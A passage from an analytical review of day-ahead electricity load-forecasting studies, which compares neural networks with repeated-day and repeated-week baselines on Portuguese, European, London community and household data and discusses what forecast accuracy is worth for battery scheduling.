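| LSTM | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.34 |

These are ratios of percentage errors, so hours with low load count a little more than they would in a ratio of MAEs. This weighting hardly matters here, because the ensembles' RMSE ratios against the weekly rule are almost the same, from 0.45 to 0.53.

All five designs beat the weekly rule. Even a typical single TFT cut the error by 22 percent, and the N-BEATS ensemble cut it by 56 percent. Choosing among the designs mattered much less than replacing the weekly rule. The best and worst ensembles differed by 0.33 percentage points, while the worst ensemble beat the weekly rule by 2.06 points.

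### How much the ranking of designs means

Ensembling cut the TFT's MAPE by 35 percent, compared with 12 to 22 percent for the other designs, and moved it from a distant last place to third. Pelekis and colleagues attribute this to overfitting in the individual TFTs and large differences between them. But the 30 TFTs had similar scores, with a standard deviation of only 0.17 points, so they must have been about equally inaccurate overall but wrong at different hours, which is when a median helps most. Ensembling also roughly halved the TFT's squared RMSE. If the errors combine as in the previous section's ensemble calculation, about half of a typical TFT's error variance came from its random start, compared with about a fifth for the TCN.

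N-BEATS and the MLP were tied as single networks and differed only as ensembles. In a statistical test of the methods' average ranks over the test year, N-BEATS came first and the MLP was clearly ahead of the other three. But the test compares the ensembles only as tuned, and the results of tuning depend heavily on luck. In an earlier draft of the study, which did not yet include the TFT, the MLP ensemble had a MAPE of 2.34 and came last of four. Pelekis and colleagues then retuned it with wider layers, larger batches and no regularization, and its MAPE fell to 2.02. The results for the other three designs stayed the same. Retuning one network therefore changed its score by 0.32 points, almost exactly the gap between first and last place in the final table, so I would not choose an architecture based on that ranking.

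Tuning the MLP and training all 30 copies took 262 minutes. The TFT took more than four and a half days on the same machine and produced a slightly worse ensemble than the MLP, while N-BEATS took about two days and beat the MLP by 0.12 points. Pelekis and colleagues cite an estimate from a book on smart grids that an improvement of this size, if it carried over to more detailed forecasts, could save at least $3 million in imbalance costs. The saving would depend on which forecast a grid company uses now, and the comparison includes no such forecast.

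### Holidays, winter and weekends

To find out when each method fails, Pelekis and colleagues ran a regression for each one, with its percentage error in each hour of 2021 as the outcome. The explanatory variables were the time of day, the season, the temperature in Lisbon, and markers for weekends and national holidays. These are some of the coefficients, in percentage points of error:

| Method | Holiday | Winter | Weekend |
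|---|---|---|---|
| Daily rule | 4.92 | 1.30 | 6.04 |
| Weekly rule | 6.64 | 4.93 | 0.45 |
| N-BEATS | 3.58 | 1.04 | 0.21 |
| MLP | 4.49 | 1.08 | 0.34 |
| TFT | 4.18 | 1.37 | 0.31 |
| TCN | 5.47 | 1.56 | 0.22 |
| LSTM | 3.80 | 1.28 | 0.62 |

The regression equation has no constant term, and each method's coefficients add up to roughly its average error without one. The coefficients therefore include part of the ordinary error and exaggerate the effect of each condition. Comparing methods within a column is safer than reading 6.64 as the error a holiday adds.

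Holidays hurt the weekly rule most, because each one causes an error on the day and another a week later. Around Christmas, many people also take off the days between the holidays, and the rule repeats that low demand in its January forecasts. The regression's holiday marker covers only the holiday itself, so the second error ends up in other coefficients, including the one for winter.

The rule avoids some of these errors because several Portuguese national holidays fall exactly a week apart. It forecasts the 8 December holiday from the one on 1 December, and New Year's Day from Christmas Day, so it gets the second holiday of each pair about right by accident. In 2021 the same happened with Corpus Christi on 3 June and Portugal Day on 10 June. Of the eight national holidays that fell on weekdays that year, the rule copied three from another holiday. It would do worse in a country or year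 with fewer such pairs.

The networks also did badly on holidays, though better than either rule. N-BEATS had a MAPE of 6.28 percent on those days and the LSTM 7.22 percent, both more than three times the average for the year. Pelekis and colleagues take the N-BEATS figure as a sign that the network can capture the changed load on national holidays. That is hard to believe, because the network had no calendar, and the load up to midnight on 4 October contains almost no sign that the next day is Republic Day, except perhaps a slightly unusual evening. More likely, N-BEATS forecast an ordinary day, as the weekly rule did, but forecast it more accurately.

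The gap between the weekly rule and the networks is widest in winter. Pelekis and colleagues point to the Christmas period and to week-to-week changes in temperature, which alter heating demand. A cold spell shows up in a network's input the next day, but it takes seven days to affect the weekly rule, which may then repeat the cold-weather demand after the cold has gone. These results cover only one winter, and it was unusual because Portugal entered a second general lockdown in mid-January 2021.

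Weekends are a problem mainly for the daily rule, which also fails on Mondays. The regression counts Mondays as weekdays, and those errors probably explain why the daily rule's midday coefficient is 4.65, compared with 1.55 for the weekly rule. Among the networks, the LSTM had the largest weekend coefficient. Pelekis and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of carrying information across five working days. That explanation fits how LSTMs work, but a difference of a few tenths of a point is weak evidence for it.

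### Adding the observed temperature

Pelekis and colleagues then retrained the ensembles with Lisbon's temperature as an additional input. The MAPE fell from 2.02 to 1.92 for the MLP, from 2.17 to 2.06 for the TFT, from 2.22 to 2.12 for the TCN and from 2.23 to 2.20 for the LSTM, but rose from 1.90 to 2.00 for N-BEATS. Pelekis and colleagues suggest that N-BEATS copes poorly with extra inputs because its designers built it for a single series. None of the ensembles with temperature beat N-BEATS without it.

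Pelekis and colleagues used measured temperatures because they could not find public weather forecasts going back to 2013. A working system predicting tomorrow's demand would have to use forecast temperatures, which contain errors, so it would normally gain less from them.

Surprisingly, near-perfect knowledge of the weather improved the forecasts by at most a tenth of a percentage point. Perhaps the previous day's load already reflects most of the effect of temperature. The weather data was also crude, since it came from a single station in Lisbon for the whole country, and the networks kept the settings that the search had chosen for load alone. The result is therefore only weak evidence that temperature matters little for Portuguese load.

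### What the baselines left out

Both baselines in the study repeat a single earlier day. Neither averages several weeks, treats a holiday as a Sunday or adjusts for temperature. Pelekis and colleagues say the networks' better results were expected because naive rules involve no learning. The study did not compare the networks with a regression on calendar and weather or with the grid operator's forecast, either of which would have been a stronger baseline.

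Averaging past weeks probably can't explain the result by itself. Under the first section's assumptions, a forecast equal to the exact weekly profile has an RMSE 0.71 times that of the weekly rule, while the Portuguese ensembles reached 0.45 to 0.53. (The typical single TFT, at 0.75, did no better than a mean of eight past weeks would under those assumptions.) The networks must have predicted part of each day's deviation from the normal profile, and the obvious source is the previous day's demand.

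How sophisticated does a model need to be to do this? Suppose that a day's deviation from the normal profile has variance $s^2$, that its correlation with the previous day's deviation is $r$, and that deviations a week apart are unrelated. A forecaster who knows the profile can add $r$ times yesterday's deviation to it. The error variance is then $s^2(1-r^2)$, compared with $2s^2$ for the weekly rule, so the relative RMSE is

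$$\sqrt{\frac{1-r^2}{2}}$$

At $r = 0.66$ this gives 0.53, the LSTM's result, and at $r = 0.77$ it gives 0.45, the N-BEATS result. It is unknown whether Portuguese load has correlations that high, and holidays violate the assumptions. Still, a weekly profile and one coefficient might achieve most of the networks' improvement over the repeated week. The comparison can't show whether a network learned subtle patterns or only learned to carry forward yesterday's deviation from the weekly profile.

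The study is good evidence that networks given only past load can roughly halve the error of the weekly rule on a national grid. It does not show whether they would beat any method a competent forecaster would use.

### Quarter-hourly load and the pandemic

In an earlier companion paper, Pelekis and colleagues forecast Portuguese load in 15-minute steps and compared N-BEATS, an LSTM and a TCN with a more demanding baseline, pattern sequence forecasting. This method groups past days with similar load profiles and labels each day by its group. It then finds earlier occurrences of the most recent sequence of labels and combines the days that followed them into a forecast.

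On the test year 2019, the two versions of the pattern method had MAPEs of 3.33 and 3.58 percent. The best N-BEATS network had a MAPE of 2.00 percent, the best LSTM 2.09 and the best TCN 2.24. Their relative errors against the better pattern method were 0.60, 0.63 and 0.67. The LSTM and TCN also received calendar covariates, including a holiday marker. N-BEATS had the lowest error without these covariates, and was less accurate with them.

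Two features of the test favoured the networks. First, they received the actual load of each finished day before forecasting the next. Pelekis and colleagues write that this procedure was not applicable to the pattern method, which may have worked from older information as a result. Second, the score above for each network design is the lowest of six, obtained with different settings and window lengths. The six LSTM scores ranged from 2.09 to 2.57 percent, a wider spread than the one between the three best networks.

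The paper's second experiment examined forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic. Portugal's first lockdown began in mid-March 2020, and the government started to relax it in early May. Load fell sharply as shops, restaurants and hotels closed, and the shape of the average day changed too. Pelekis and colleagues retrained the best network of each design on data up to 2018, used 2019 for validation and tested on 2020. Errors rose in spring and summer. In the lockdown months, N-BEATS and the LSTM lost the most accuracy and the TCN lost much less. They suggest this is because the TCN had fitted the earlier years less closely. That is plausible, but it rests on one network per design.

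The weekly rule adapts quickly, so a sudden break like this is its best chance to beat the networks. The 2020 test did not include the rule, so we can't tell from these results whether the networks lost to a repeated week in April 2020. The later study offers some reassurance. It used networks trained on pre-pandemic data and chose their settings on the most disrupted year in the data, yet every ensemble's average error over 2021 was close to half the rule's or lower, although an annual average could hide several bad weeks. A network can also follow a change in the level of demand without retraining, because its inputs fall when demand falls.

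### The same test in 27 countries

The Portuguese result might depend on the choice of country. In *Transfer Learning for Day-Ahead Load Forecasting*, Tzortzis, Pelekis and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment on 27 European national series, again with 2021 as the test year. They used only ensembles of 20 MLPs. They trained one version only on the target country's load. They trained the others first on other countries, either all 26 or only those with similar load profiles, and then on the target country.

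The weekly rule lost in all 27 countries. A selection of the results, as MAPEs in percent:

| Country | Weekly rule | MLP trained on own load | Better of the two transfer versions | Own-load MLP relative to weekly rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 5.75 | 2.26 | 2.08 | 0.39 |
| Spain | 4.51 | 2.00 | 1.95 | 0.44 |
| Greece | 7.97 | 3.66 | 3.39 | 0.46 |
| Portugal | 4.31 | 2.24 | 2.23 | 0.52 |
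| France | 7.15 | 4.53 | 2.22 | 0.63 |
| Germany | 4.26 | 2.76 | 2.42 | 0.65 |
| Netherlands | 5.59 | 4.21 | 4.16 | 0.75 |
| Switzerland | 6.25 | 4.71 | 3.97 | 0.75 |

The relative error of the own-load MLP ranges from 0.39 in Finland to 0.75 in Switzerland, with a median of 0.52, close to Portugal's value. MAPE alone would give a different impression of how countries compare. The Greek network has a larger error than the German one, but repeating the previous week is much less accurate for Greek load, and the network removes more of that baseline's error in Greece.

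The MLP trained only on French load had twice the error of the one pre-trained on other countries. Five years of data should be plenty for an MLP, so the result shows how badly a training run can go. On average, pre-training reduced the error only slightly, by 0.18 percentage points when it used all other countries and 0.24 when it used similar ones. For Portugal, the MLP in this study had a MAPE of 2.24 percent, against 2.02 percent for the same type of network and test year in the five-network study. Slight differences in training data, cleaning and tuning together accounted for the 0.22-point gap.

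Tzortzis and colleagues say they included the weekly rule to check that their set-up was valid, "rather than to actually benchmark" the networks. It works well for detecting a network that has failed to learn the weekly cycle, but it can't do much more than that.

### Later comparisons

No one appears to have repeated the five-network comparison on Portuguese load since 2023. *Any-Quantile Probabilistic Forecasting of Short-Term Electricity Demand* (2024) applies a version of N-BEATS to 35 European countries, but uses it to forecast the whole range of possible loads. The live benchmark by Genov and colleagues has a seasonal naive baseline and grid operators' forecasts, but its six market zones do not include Portugal.

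The closest successor, *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2026), tested ten methods on the load of the transmission grid in Baden-Württemberg, Germany, in 2024 and 2025, forecasting four days ahead. Its baseline repeats the last day of the same type (workday, Saturday, or Sunday and holiday), which fixes one weakness of the weekly rule. The best model's error was still 59.6 percent lower than the baseline's, a relative error of 0.40. That model was a standard transformer, a network built mainly from attention layers, and its error was 8.3 percent lower than that of the best network of another kind. As in Portugal, the network designs differed far less in error from each other than from the naive rule.

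The German networks had more help than the Portuguese ones. They received holiday markers and weather data, including sunshine, and Hertel and colleagues retrained them every month. Removing the weather and calendar inputs made the transformer much worse, whereas temperature had only a small effect in Portugal. Rooftop solar panels are a likely reason, because their output reduces the load the grid operator measures. But the weather inputs were again reconstructions of the actual weather, and the test assumed that every load reading arrives immediately, so Hertel and colleagues warn that the networks' errors may be unrealistically low.

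Even with a holiday marker, Chronos-2, a foundation model in the same test, forecast too much load for 24 December, which is not an official holiday in Germany. It forecast Ascension Day correctly but not the long weekend that followed.

In the master's thesis *How Power System Structure Shapes Short-Term Electricity Forecasting Performance*, Fischer (2026) tested models on Portuguese consumption in 2024 and 2025. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, beat the LSTMs and other recurrent networks. For forecasts exactly 24 hours ahead, the Portuguese errors were around 6 to 7 percent. The weekly rule had an error of 4.29 percent in 2021, but the years, data and forecasting task differ, so this doesn't prove that the rule would have beaten Fischer's models. Fischer used ARIMA, a classical statistical model, as the simple benchmark and did not test a repeated week.

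## Energy communities in London: how much training data a neural network needs

The Portuguese networks trained on seven years of national load data. An energy community is a group of households or organisations that produce, store and share electricity locally. It has far fewer users than a country and, at first, no data. If it owns a battery, it needs a load forecast from the start to decide when to charge.

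Moosbrugger, Seiler and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Load Forecasting in Energy Communities through Transfer Learning using Open-Access Synthetic*, simulated a new energy community by adding up the 2010 load of 74 German households and treating 1 January as its first day. An LSTM made its first forecast on day 24 and was retrained every week on all the data measured so far. Pre-training it on synthetic load profiles cut its mean squared error from 0.34 to 0.13. The test did not include a weekly seasonal naive baseline, so it is unclear whether the community should have used a network at all in its first year.

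The same group's larger study, from 2025, does include the rule. Its data come from a London project, led by the local grid company UK Power Networks, that used smart meters to record the half-hourly consumption of 5,567 households between November 2011 and February 2014. The researchers grouped homes into virtual communities of 1, 2, 10, 50 and 100 households, with 20 communities of each size, and forecast each community's hourly load a day ahead.

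They compared the weekly rule with three neural networks and k-nearest neighbours (KNN). The networks were an LSTM, a transformer and an xLSTM, a 2024 redesign of the LSTM with different gates and memory. KNN has no weights to train. It finds the past cases whose inputs most resemble tomorrow's and averages the loads that followed.

### The crossover between six and nine months

The main test covered communities of 50 households in the last quarter of 2013. The table gives the MAE as a percentage of the average load (normalised MAE) for different amounts of training data. Each figure is a mean over 20 communities. The networks were pre-trained on synthetic profiles.

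| Training data | Weekly rule | KNN | xLSTM | LSTM | Transformer | Best network relative to weekly rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 12.79 | 15.81 | 18.22 | 14.87 | 16.56 | 1.16 |
| 4 months | 12.79 | 15.79 | 17.56 | 15.24 | 16.76 | 1.19 |
| 6 months | 12.79 | 16.40 | 14.57 | 13.46 | 15.06 | 1.05 |
| 9 months | 12.79 | 12.59 | 11.56 | 11.56 | 11.20 | 0.88 |
| 12 months | 12.79 | 11.24 | 11.16 | 10.84 | 10.91 | 0.85 |
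| 15 months | 12.79 | 11.22 | 10.83 | 10.77 | 10.95 | 0.84 |

The weekly rule uses only the previous week's data, so its error is the same in every row. All three networks have higher errors than the rule with up to six months of training data, and lower errors with nine months. They barely improve after twelve months. The researchers recommend that a new community start with the weekly rule and switch to a network after nine months.

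The networks were less accurate than the seasonal naive rule even though their inputs included the rule's forecast. For each hour of the next day, the inputs were the load one, two and three weeks earlier, along with calendar and weather data. Copying the load from one week earlier would have given an error of about 12.79 percent.

### Why a short history fails

The nine-month training set ran from January to September 2013. Assuming the shorter sets also ended in September, the six-month set started in April and the two-month set in August. The networks trained on the shorter sets therefore forecast London demand for autumn and Christmas with no winter data.

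The KNN results suggest that including winter in the training data mattered more than the amount of data. Expanding the data from two months to six tripled the number of past days KNN could choose from, yet the error rose slightly, from 15.81 to 16.40 percent. Adding January to March then cut it to 12.59 percent. KNN averages past loads, so its forecast for a December evening can't exceed the highest load in its training data.

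The weekly rule doesn't have this problem. Suppose a community's evening load climbs steadily from 30 kW at the start of October to 43 kW at the end of December, 13 weeks later. The rule's forecast is always about 1 kW too low, while the forecast from a method that has learned the average summer evening is 13 kW too low by the end.

A network could avoid the error by relying on last week's load, but training on summer data does little to favour that input. In August and September the load at 19:00 is much the same every week, so the hour of the day predicts it about as well as last week's load does. Training can put the weight on either input, or split it between them, with almost the same training error. In autumn, last week's load rises with demand, but the code for 19:00 stays the same. The network also has to extrapolate to temperatures and dates outside its training range. Training it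 to forecast the change from last week's load should make this failure to generalise less severe.

*Peak-Aware Short-Term Load Forecasting Across Distribution Grid Aggregation Levels* (2026) also deals with short histories, training its models on a single block of 90 days chosen by season. Among a separate set of customers, demand was lower in warm months, and higher and more alike in cold ones. The researchers therefore forecast autumn 2024 with models trained on the previous winter, although the summer data were more recent.

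If missing seasons are the cause, nine months is not a general threshold. A community that starts collecting data in October has its winter data by March and might do well with a network the following autumn, even if it discards the summer data. One that starts in April has the problem shown in the table. The London tests varied the length of the history but not the starting month, so they can't show how much the starting month matters.

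### Pre-training on synthetic profiles

Synthetic load profiles are standard curves that give a typical customer group's electricity demand for every hour of the year. They are publicly available, raise no privacy problem, and include winter. A network can learn the general shape of household demand from them before it sees any local data. The researchers used German profiles for London.

With two months of local data, pre-training lowered the error by an average of 1.97 percentage points across the three networks. The LSTM improved most, from 18.35 to 14.87 percent, while the transformer's error fell by 1.5 points and the xLSTM's by 0.9. With four months of data, pre-training helped only the LSTM, and with twelve it made all three networks slightly worse.

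With or without pre-training, every network lost to the weekly rule with six months of training data and beat it with nine. Perhaps the networks lose what they learned about winter in pre-training when they then train on local summer data. Foundation models forecast without local training, and the same group has since applied them to new communities in *Zero-Shot Weekly Load Forecasting for the Early-Stage Operation of Energy Communities* (Wohlgenannt, Moosbrugger and colleagues, 2026).

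### From one household to a hundred

With a year of training data, the errors by community size were as follows.

| Households | Weekly rule | KNN | xLSTM | LSTM | Transformer | Best network relative to weekly rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.25 | 53.84 | 49.01 | 49.79 | 48.58 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 44.98 | 39.04 | 36.59 | 37.55 | 36.45 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 24.86 | 21.63 | 21.12 | 21.13 | 21.20 | 0.85 |
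| 50 | 12.79 | 11.24 | 11.16 | 10.84 | 10.91 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 10.10 | 8.94 | 8.45 | 8.33 | 8.40 | 0.82 |

Grouping households reduces forecast error far more than changing the method. The weekly rule's error for 100 homes is less than a quarter of the best network's error for one home. Individual habits partly average out across homes. If the errors of different homes were independent, the rule's error for 100 homes would be a tenth of its error for one, or 5.7 percent. The actual figure is 10.1 percent, because cold weather and holidays affect every home at once.

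The researchers conclude that the networks' lead over the rule grows with community size. In percentage points it shrinks, from 8.7 for a single home to 1.8 for a hundred. The relative error hardly moves, staying between 0.81 and 0.85 with no clear trend. (Whether a percentage of average load is a sensible score for a single home, with its sharp and irregular peaks, is a separate problem.)

The London networks' relative error of 0.85 is a modest improvement over the baseline compared with the 0.44 to 0.52 of the Portuguese ensembles. One likely reason is that the London networks did not receive the previous day's load, so they could not adjust for how it differed from the normal profile. That restriction can be realistic, since meter readings may arrive late.

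It also makes simple averaging competitive with the networks. Under the assumptions of the first section, the mean of the last three weeks has an error 0.82 times that of the weekly rule, which is about as good as the networks. The mean would do worse if load climbed through the autumn. In their earlier paper, Moosbrugger and colleagues mention forecasting a Sunday by averaging the last few Sundays, but neither study tests this. We therefore can't tell whether the networks in London learned anything beyond what a simple average captures.

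### Two hundred parameters are enough

The networks in these tables are tiny by current standards, with about 5,000 parameters (adjustable numbers) each. The researchers also tried sizes from 100 to 80,000 parameters on the 50-household communities, using a year of data. A transformer with 200 parameters had an error of 10.82 percent, the lowest of any size. A linear layer that turns a week of hourly loads into a day-ahead forecast has 4,056 parameters. The small transformer needs fewer because its inputs already include the relevant hours of past weeks.

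At 100 parameters, both the transformer and the LSTM did badly, with errors of about 20 percent. Increasing the size from 5,000 to 80,000 parameters did not help, and the recurrent designs got worse. The LSTM's error rose from 10.84 to 12.46 percent and the xLSTM's from 11.16 to 12.53 percent, leaving both barely ahead of the weekly rule. A year of data contains only 365 days, so a network with 80,000 weights can fit much of the noise.

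### One city and one autumn

All these results come from London homes in 2012 to 2014, when few of them had a heat pump or an electric car. Either can change the size and timing of a home's demand peaks.

The results varied little with the choice of test quarter. The researchers repeated the test on each quarter of 2013, training on the other three. The best network's relative error was 0.84, 0.83, 0.84 and 0.88, so the last quarter was the least favourable to the networks. However, in the first three tests, some or all of the training data came from after the test period, and a real forecaster would not have that data.

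Testing on the last quarter also makes the rule look slightly more accurate than it is. Its Christmas forecasts were wrong, but the matching errors a week after Christmas Day and Boxing Day fall on 1 and 2 January, just after the test period. The networks also struggled at Christmas. In one sample community, the transformer's daily error was around 10 percent on most days until mid-December. It reached 36.6 percent on one of the worst days, when the forecast was too high from noon to midnight.

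### What the forecasts were worth to a shared battery

The researchers then gave each community a shared battery with 12 kWh of capacity per household. They took hourly prices from the Austrian power exchange EXAA, which publishes them a day ahead. An optimisation program used each forecast to plan the next day's charging and discharging at the lowest cost. The table shows the savings in the last quarter of 2013, as a percentage of the electricity bill without a battery.

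| Households | Weekly rule | KNN | xLSTM | LSTM | Transformer | Perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | 2.10 | 2.87 | 2.85 | 2.96 | 6.16 |
| 2 | 3.55 | 4.23 | 4.76 | 4.57 | 4.74 | 7.82 |
| 10 | 6.69 | 7.21 | 7.18 | 7.15 | 7.12 | 8.98 |
| 50 | 7.93 | 8.01 | 8.04 | 8.06 | 8.06 | 8.79 |
| 100 | 8.28 | 8.28 | 8.37 | 8.36 | 8.39 | 8.97 |

For 50 households, the best network saved 8.06 percent, KNN 8.01 percent and the weekly rule 7.93 percent. The transformer saved €936 over the quarter and the weekly rule saved €919, a difference of about 32 cents per household, not counting the cost of setting up the transformer. For ten households, KNN saved slightly more than any of the networks, even though its error was larger.

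The form of the scheduling problem explains why accuracy counted for so little. Let $\lambda_p$ be the price in hour $p$, $\hat{L}_p$ the forecast load, and $c_p$ and $d_p$ the battery's charging and discharging. The planned cost is

$$\sum_p \lambda_p\,(\hat{L}_p + c_p - d_p) = \sum_p \lambda_p \hat{L}_p + \sum_p \lambda_p\,(c_p - d_p)$$

The battery cannot change the first sum, so the program minimises only the second, which contains no load. It charges when electricity is cheap and discharges when it is expensive, and it knows the prices exactly. The forecast enters only through a safety margin. The grid must supply at least 15 percent of the forecast load, so that the battery does not push unpaid surplus into the grid when demand turns out low:

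$$d_p - c_p \le 0.85\,\hat{L}_p$$

Suppose the forecast for an expensive hour is 20 kW, so the battery may deliver up to 17 kW. If the load is actually 18 kW, the grid supplies the remaining 1 kW. If it is 15 kW, the community gives away 2 kWh. If it is 24 kW, the battery could have delivered 3.4 kW more, but the community can still use that energy in another hour, so it loses only the price difference between the two hours.

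With a small enough battery, the limit never matters. For ten households sharing 5 kWh, the weekly rule, KNN and a perfect forecast all saved €10.64, and the networks came within a cent of that. With 200 kWh, the limit mattered often, and savings ranged from 8.75 percent for the rule to 12.15 percent for the perfect forecast, with the best network at 9.46 percent. The 15 percent margin did not apply to the perfect forecast, so its lead overstates the cost of forecast errors.

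Single homes, which have erratic loads, are the exception. For them, the networks at best roughly doubled the weekly rule's savings, though only from €4.30 to €8.85 a quarter.

### When a better forecast saves more

Forecast accuracy becomes valuable when an error in a single hour is expensive. Under a demand charge, a customer pays for the highest power drawn from the grid in the billing period. If a battery holds imports below 10 kW for 29 days but an unexpected peak then reaches 14 kW, the customer pays for 14 kW.

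Houben (2025), in *An Economic Evaluation of Supervised Learning for Short-term Forecasting and Control*, simulated an Austrian energy community with solar panels and a 14 kWh battery for one month. When the community sold its surplus at hourly market prices, planning with real forecasts saved 5.2 percent compared with a simple charging rule, and perfect forecasts saved 4.7 percent, effectively a tie. With a flat price plus a demand charge, real forecasts saved nothing and perfect ones saved 24.7 percent. The demand charge was 87 percent of that bill, so the contrast is probably larger than most communities would see.

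Forecast errors also cost more when the grid connection is weak. In *Decision-Focused Learning for Optimal Battery Scheduling Under Load and Photovoltaic Power Uncertainty*, Saleptsis, Mussetta and colleagues (2026) scheduled a battery for a small grid in Milan whose load was electric-car charging. With a 40 kW connection to the main grid, errors in the load forecast raised costs by 6.8 percent compared with perfect knowledge. With an 18 kW connection, the same forecasts raised costs by 50.6 percent, because the main grid could no longer cover the shortfall when a forecast was too low. Each missing kilowatt-hour cost €4, compared with an average purchase price of €0.23.

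They also trained a network directly on the resulting cost. For the 18 kW connection, its MAE was 8 percent higher than that of the network trained on squared error, but it was the better choice because it raised costs by only 11.9 percent. It had learned to overestimate load at critical times, so the battery held energy in reserve.

In a German community with heat pumps, transformer models gave the most accurate forecasts and also the best results when a battery had to reduce peaks, according to pv magazine's *researchers propose new models for heat pump load forecasting in energy communities* (2024).

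The evidence is less clear for self-sufficiency, where a community tries to use as much of its own electricity as possible. The London researchers expect self-sufficiency to depend more on forecasts than price-driven charging does. But Coignard, Janvier and colleagues (2021) studied communities of 2 to 95 participants in *Evaluating forecasting methods in the context of local energy communities* and found that a less accurate forecast did not necessarily reduce self-sufficiency. In *The true value of a forecast*, Putz, Gumhalter and Auer (2023) found that error measures alone were not enough to judge a forecast's value to a community with a heat pump. A community with this goal would have to test the candidate forecasts, including the weekly rule, in its own scheduling program.

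## Single homes in London, the United States and Erbil

For single homes in London, the best network's error was 0.85 times that of the weekly rule, but still almost half of the average load. *Household Electricity Demand Forecasting* (Veit, Goebel and colleagues, 2014), an early household study, found even smaller gains. It tested small neural networks and several statistical models on one home in Bavaria and one in the United States, with forecasts from 15 minutes to 24 hours ahead. The baseline was persistence, which repeats the last reading.

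In the Bavarian home, persistence beat every other method. The sensors covered only some of the lights and appliances, and 70 percent of the readings lay between 25 and 30 watts, so the last reading was usually a good forecast. On weekdays, persistence had an average MAPE of 7.2 percent, compared with 10.6 percent for the network. Load in the American home fluctuated much more, and the network beat persistence there on half-hourly and hourly data. The networks had a single hidden layer and three to seven days of training data, so these results are mainly of historical interest. The study did not test either seasonal naive rule.

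Veit and colleagues scored their forecasts by MAPE alone. In a much larger recent study, that choice would have reversed the conclusion.

### Nine networks against yesterday's load

Kavoosighafi, Eidenskog and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Benchmark of Deep Time-Series Models for Smart Meter Energy Forecasting*, trained nine recent network designs on two smart-meter datasets. The first is the hourly load of 560 homes from the same London project as the energy communities. The second, from the Pecan Street project, is the quarter-hourly load of 73 homes in New York, California and Austin. In the main London comparison, each network received 24 hours of load and forecast the next 24. The baseline, the daily seasonal naive rule, repeated those same 24 hours.

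The table shows five of the nine networks, including the best and worst on each measure. SARIMA is a classical statistical model with a daily cycle. The last three columns show each error divided by the daily rule's error.

| Method | MSE | MAE | MAPE | Relative RMSE | Relative MAE | Relative MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily rule | 0.240 | 0.241 | 0.721 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SARIMA | 0.196 | 0.246 | 0.991 | 0.90 | 1.02 | 1.37 |
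| DLinear | 0.177 | 0.227 | 1.310 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 1.82 |
| SCINet | 0.174 | 0.218 | 0.854 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 1.18 |
| PatchTST | 0.167 | 0.214 | 0.915 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 1.27 |
| iTransformer | 0.166 | 0.218 | 1.343 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 1.86 |
| Crossformer | 0.165 | 0.217 | 1.082 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 1.50 |

All nine networks beat the daily rule on squared and absolute error but do worse than it on MAPE. They cut the RMSE by 14 to 17 percent but the MAE by only 6 to 11 percent.

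The paper gives all scores in kilowatt-hours in one place, but in another it puts the baselines and networks in "normalized space". The comparison would be worthless if the daily rule and the networks were on different scales, but the reported $R^2$ values allow a check. Since $R^2 = 1 - \text{MSE}/V$, where $V$ is the variance of the load in the test data, each method's scores imply a value of $V$. This value is 0.394 for the daily rule, which has an $R^2$ of 0.391, and 0.395 for Crossformer, which has an $R^2$ of 0.582, so both are on the same scale. That scale is probably kilowatt-hours, because normalised loads have a variance of 1 over the training period and a winter test period seems unlikely to bring that down to 0.39.

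The unit of the MAPE is less clear. Longer tables in the same paper repeat the networks' MAPEs and label them as thousands, but the table with the baselines has no such label. The rule's MAPE is probably in the same unit as the networks', because SARIMA's MAPE of 0.991 falls within the networks' range, which would be unlikely if the units differed by a factor of a thousand.

A 24-hour window puts the networks at a disadvantage, because they have to forecast a Saturday from a Friday. With a full week of input, the lowest MSE was 0.133, which gives a relative RMSE of 0.74. Three more weeks of input improved this only to 0.73. The networks trained for five passes through the data. If a window starts at every hour, each pass contains more than four million examples, and Kavoosighafi and colleagues saw no improvement on the validation data when they trained for ten.

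The study has no baseline that repeats the previous week's demand, so it can't show whether the networks with a week of input would beat one. The omission may not have helped the networks much, since the previous day's demand can be a better forecast than the previous week's in homes without a strong weekly routine.

For the American homes, the paper reports only that both baselines had a negative $R^2$, which means that forecasting the test period's average load for every quarter-hour would have given a smaller squared error than repeating yesterday's load. If $V$ is the variance of the load and $r$ is its correlation with the load at the same time a day earlier, repeating yesterday's load has an MSE of about $2V(1-r)$ and therefore an $R^2$ of about $2r - 1$. In London, $r$ is 0.70, which is consistent with the reported $R^2$ of 0.39. In the American homes, $r$ must be below about 0.5 because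 $R^2$ is negative.

### A peak forecast one hour late

Suppose a home uses 0.2 kW all evening, plus 2 kW for one hour of cooking at 19:00. A forecast that predicts the right peak but puts it at 20:00 is 2 kW too low at 19:00 and 2 kW too high at 20:00. A flat forecast of 0.2 kW has no peak but is wrong only at 19:00, so its total error, whether absolute or squared, is half as large.

Meteorologists call this the double penalty, and it affects rain forecasts that have the right amount in slightly the wrong place. Haben, Ward and colleagues (2014) applied the idea to household load in *A new error measure for forecasts of household-level, high resolution electrical energy*. The flat forecast gets the better score but is often less useful. In *Why developing household level energy forecasts is difficult*, Haben points out that a battery can prepare for a peak even if the forecast timing is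 slightly wrong, but a flat forecast doesn't show when to charge.

Haben and colleagues proposed an error measure that tolerates small shifts. It rearranges the forecast values before comparing them with the actual load, and moves no value by more than $w$ time steps:

$$E^w = \min_{P} \left( \sum_i \left| (Pf)_i - x_i \right|^4 \right)^{1/4}$$

Here $f$ is the forecast, $x$ is the actual load, and $P$ is any permitted rearrangement. The fourth power gives missed peaks a very large weight. When $w = 0$, this is an ordinary error measure and the double penalty applies in full.

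A test on half-hourly data from 600 British homes compared three forecasts. The first repeated the previous week, the second was a flat line at the average load of the last seven days, and the third averaged past weeks after aligning their peaks. Under the ordinary error measure, the repeated week beat the flat line in only 105 homes, and the averaged forecast beat it in 360. When the measure allowed timing shifts of up to an hour and a half, those counts rose to 375 and 568.

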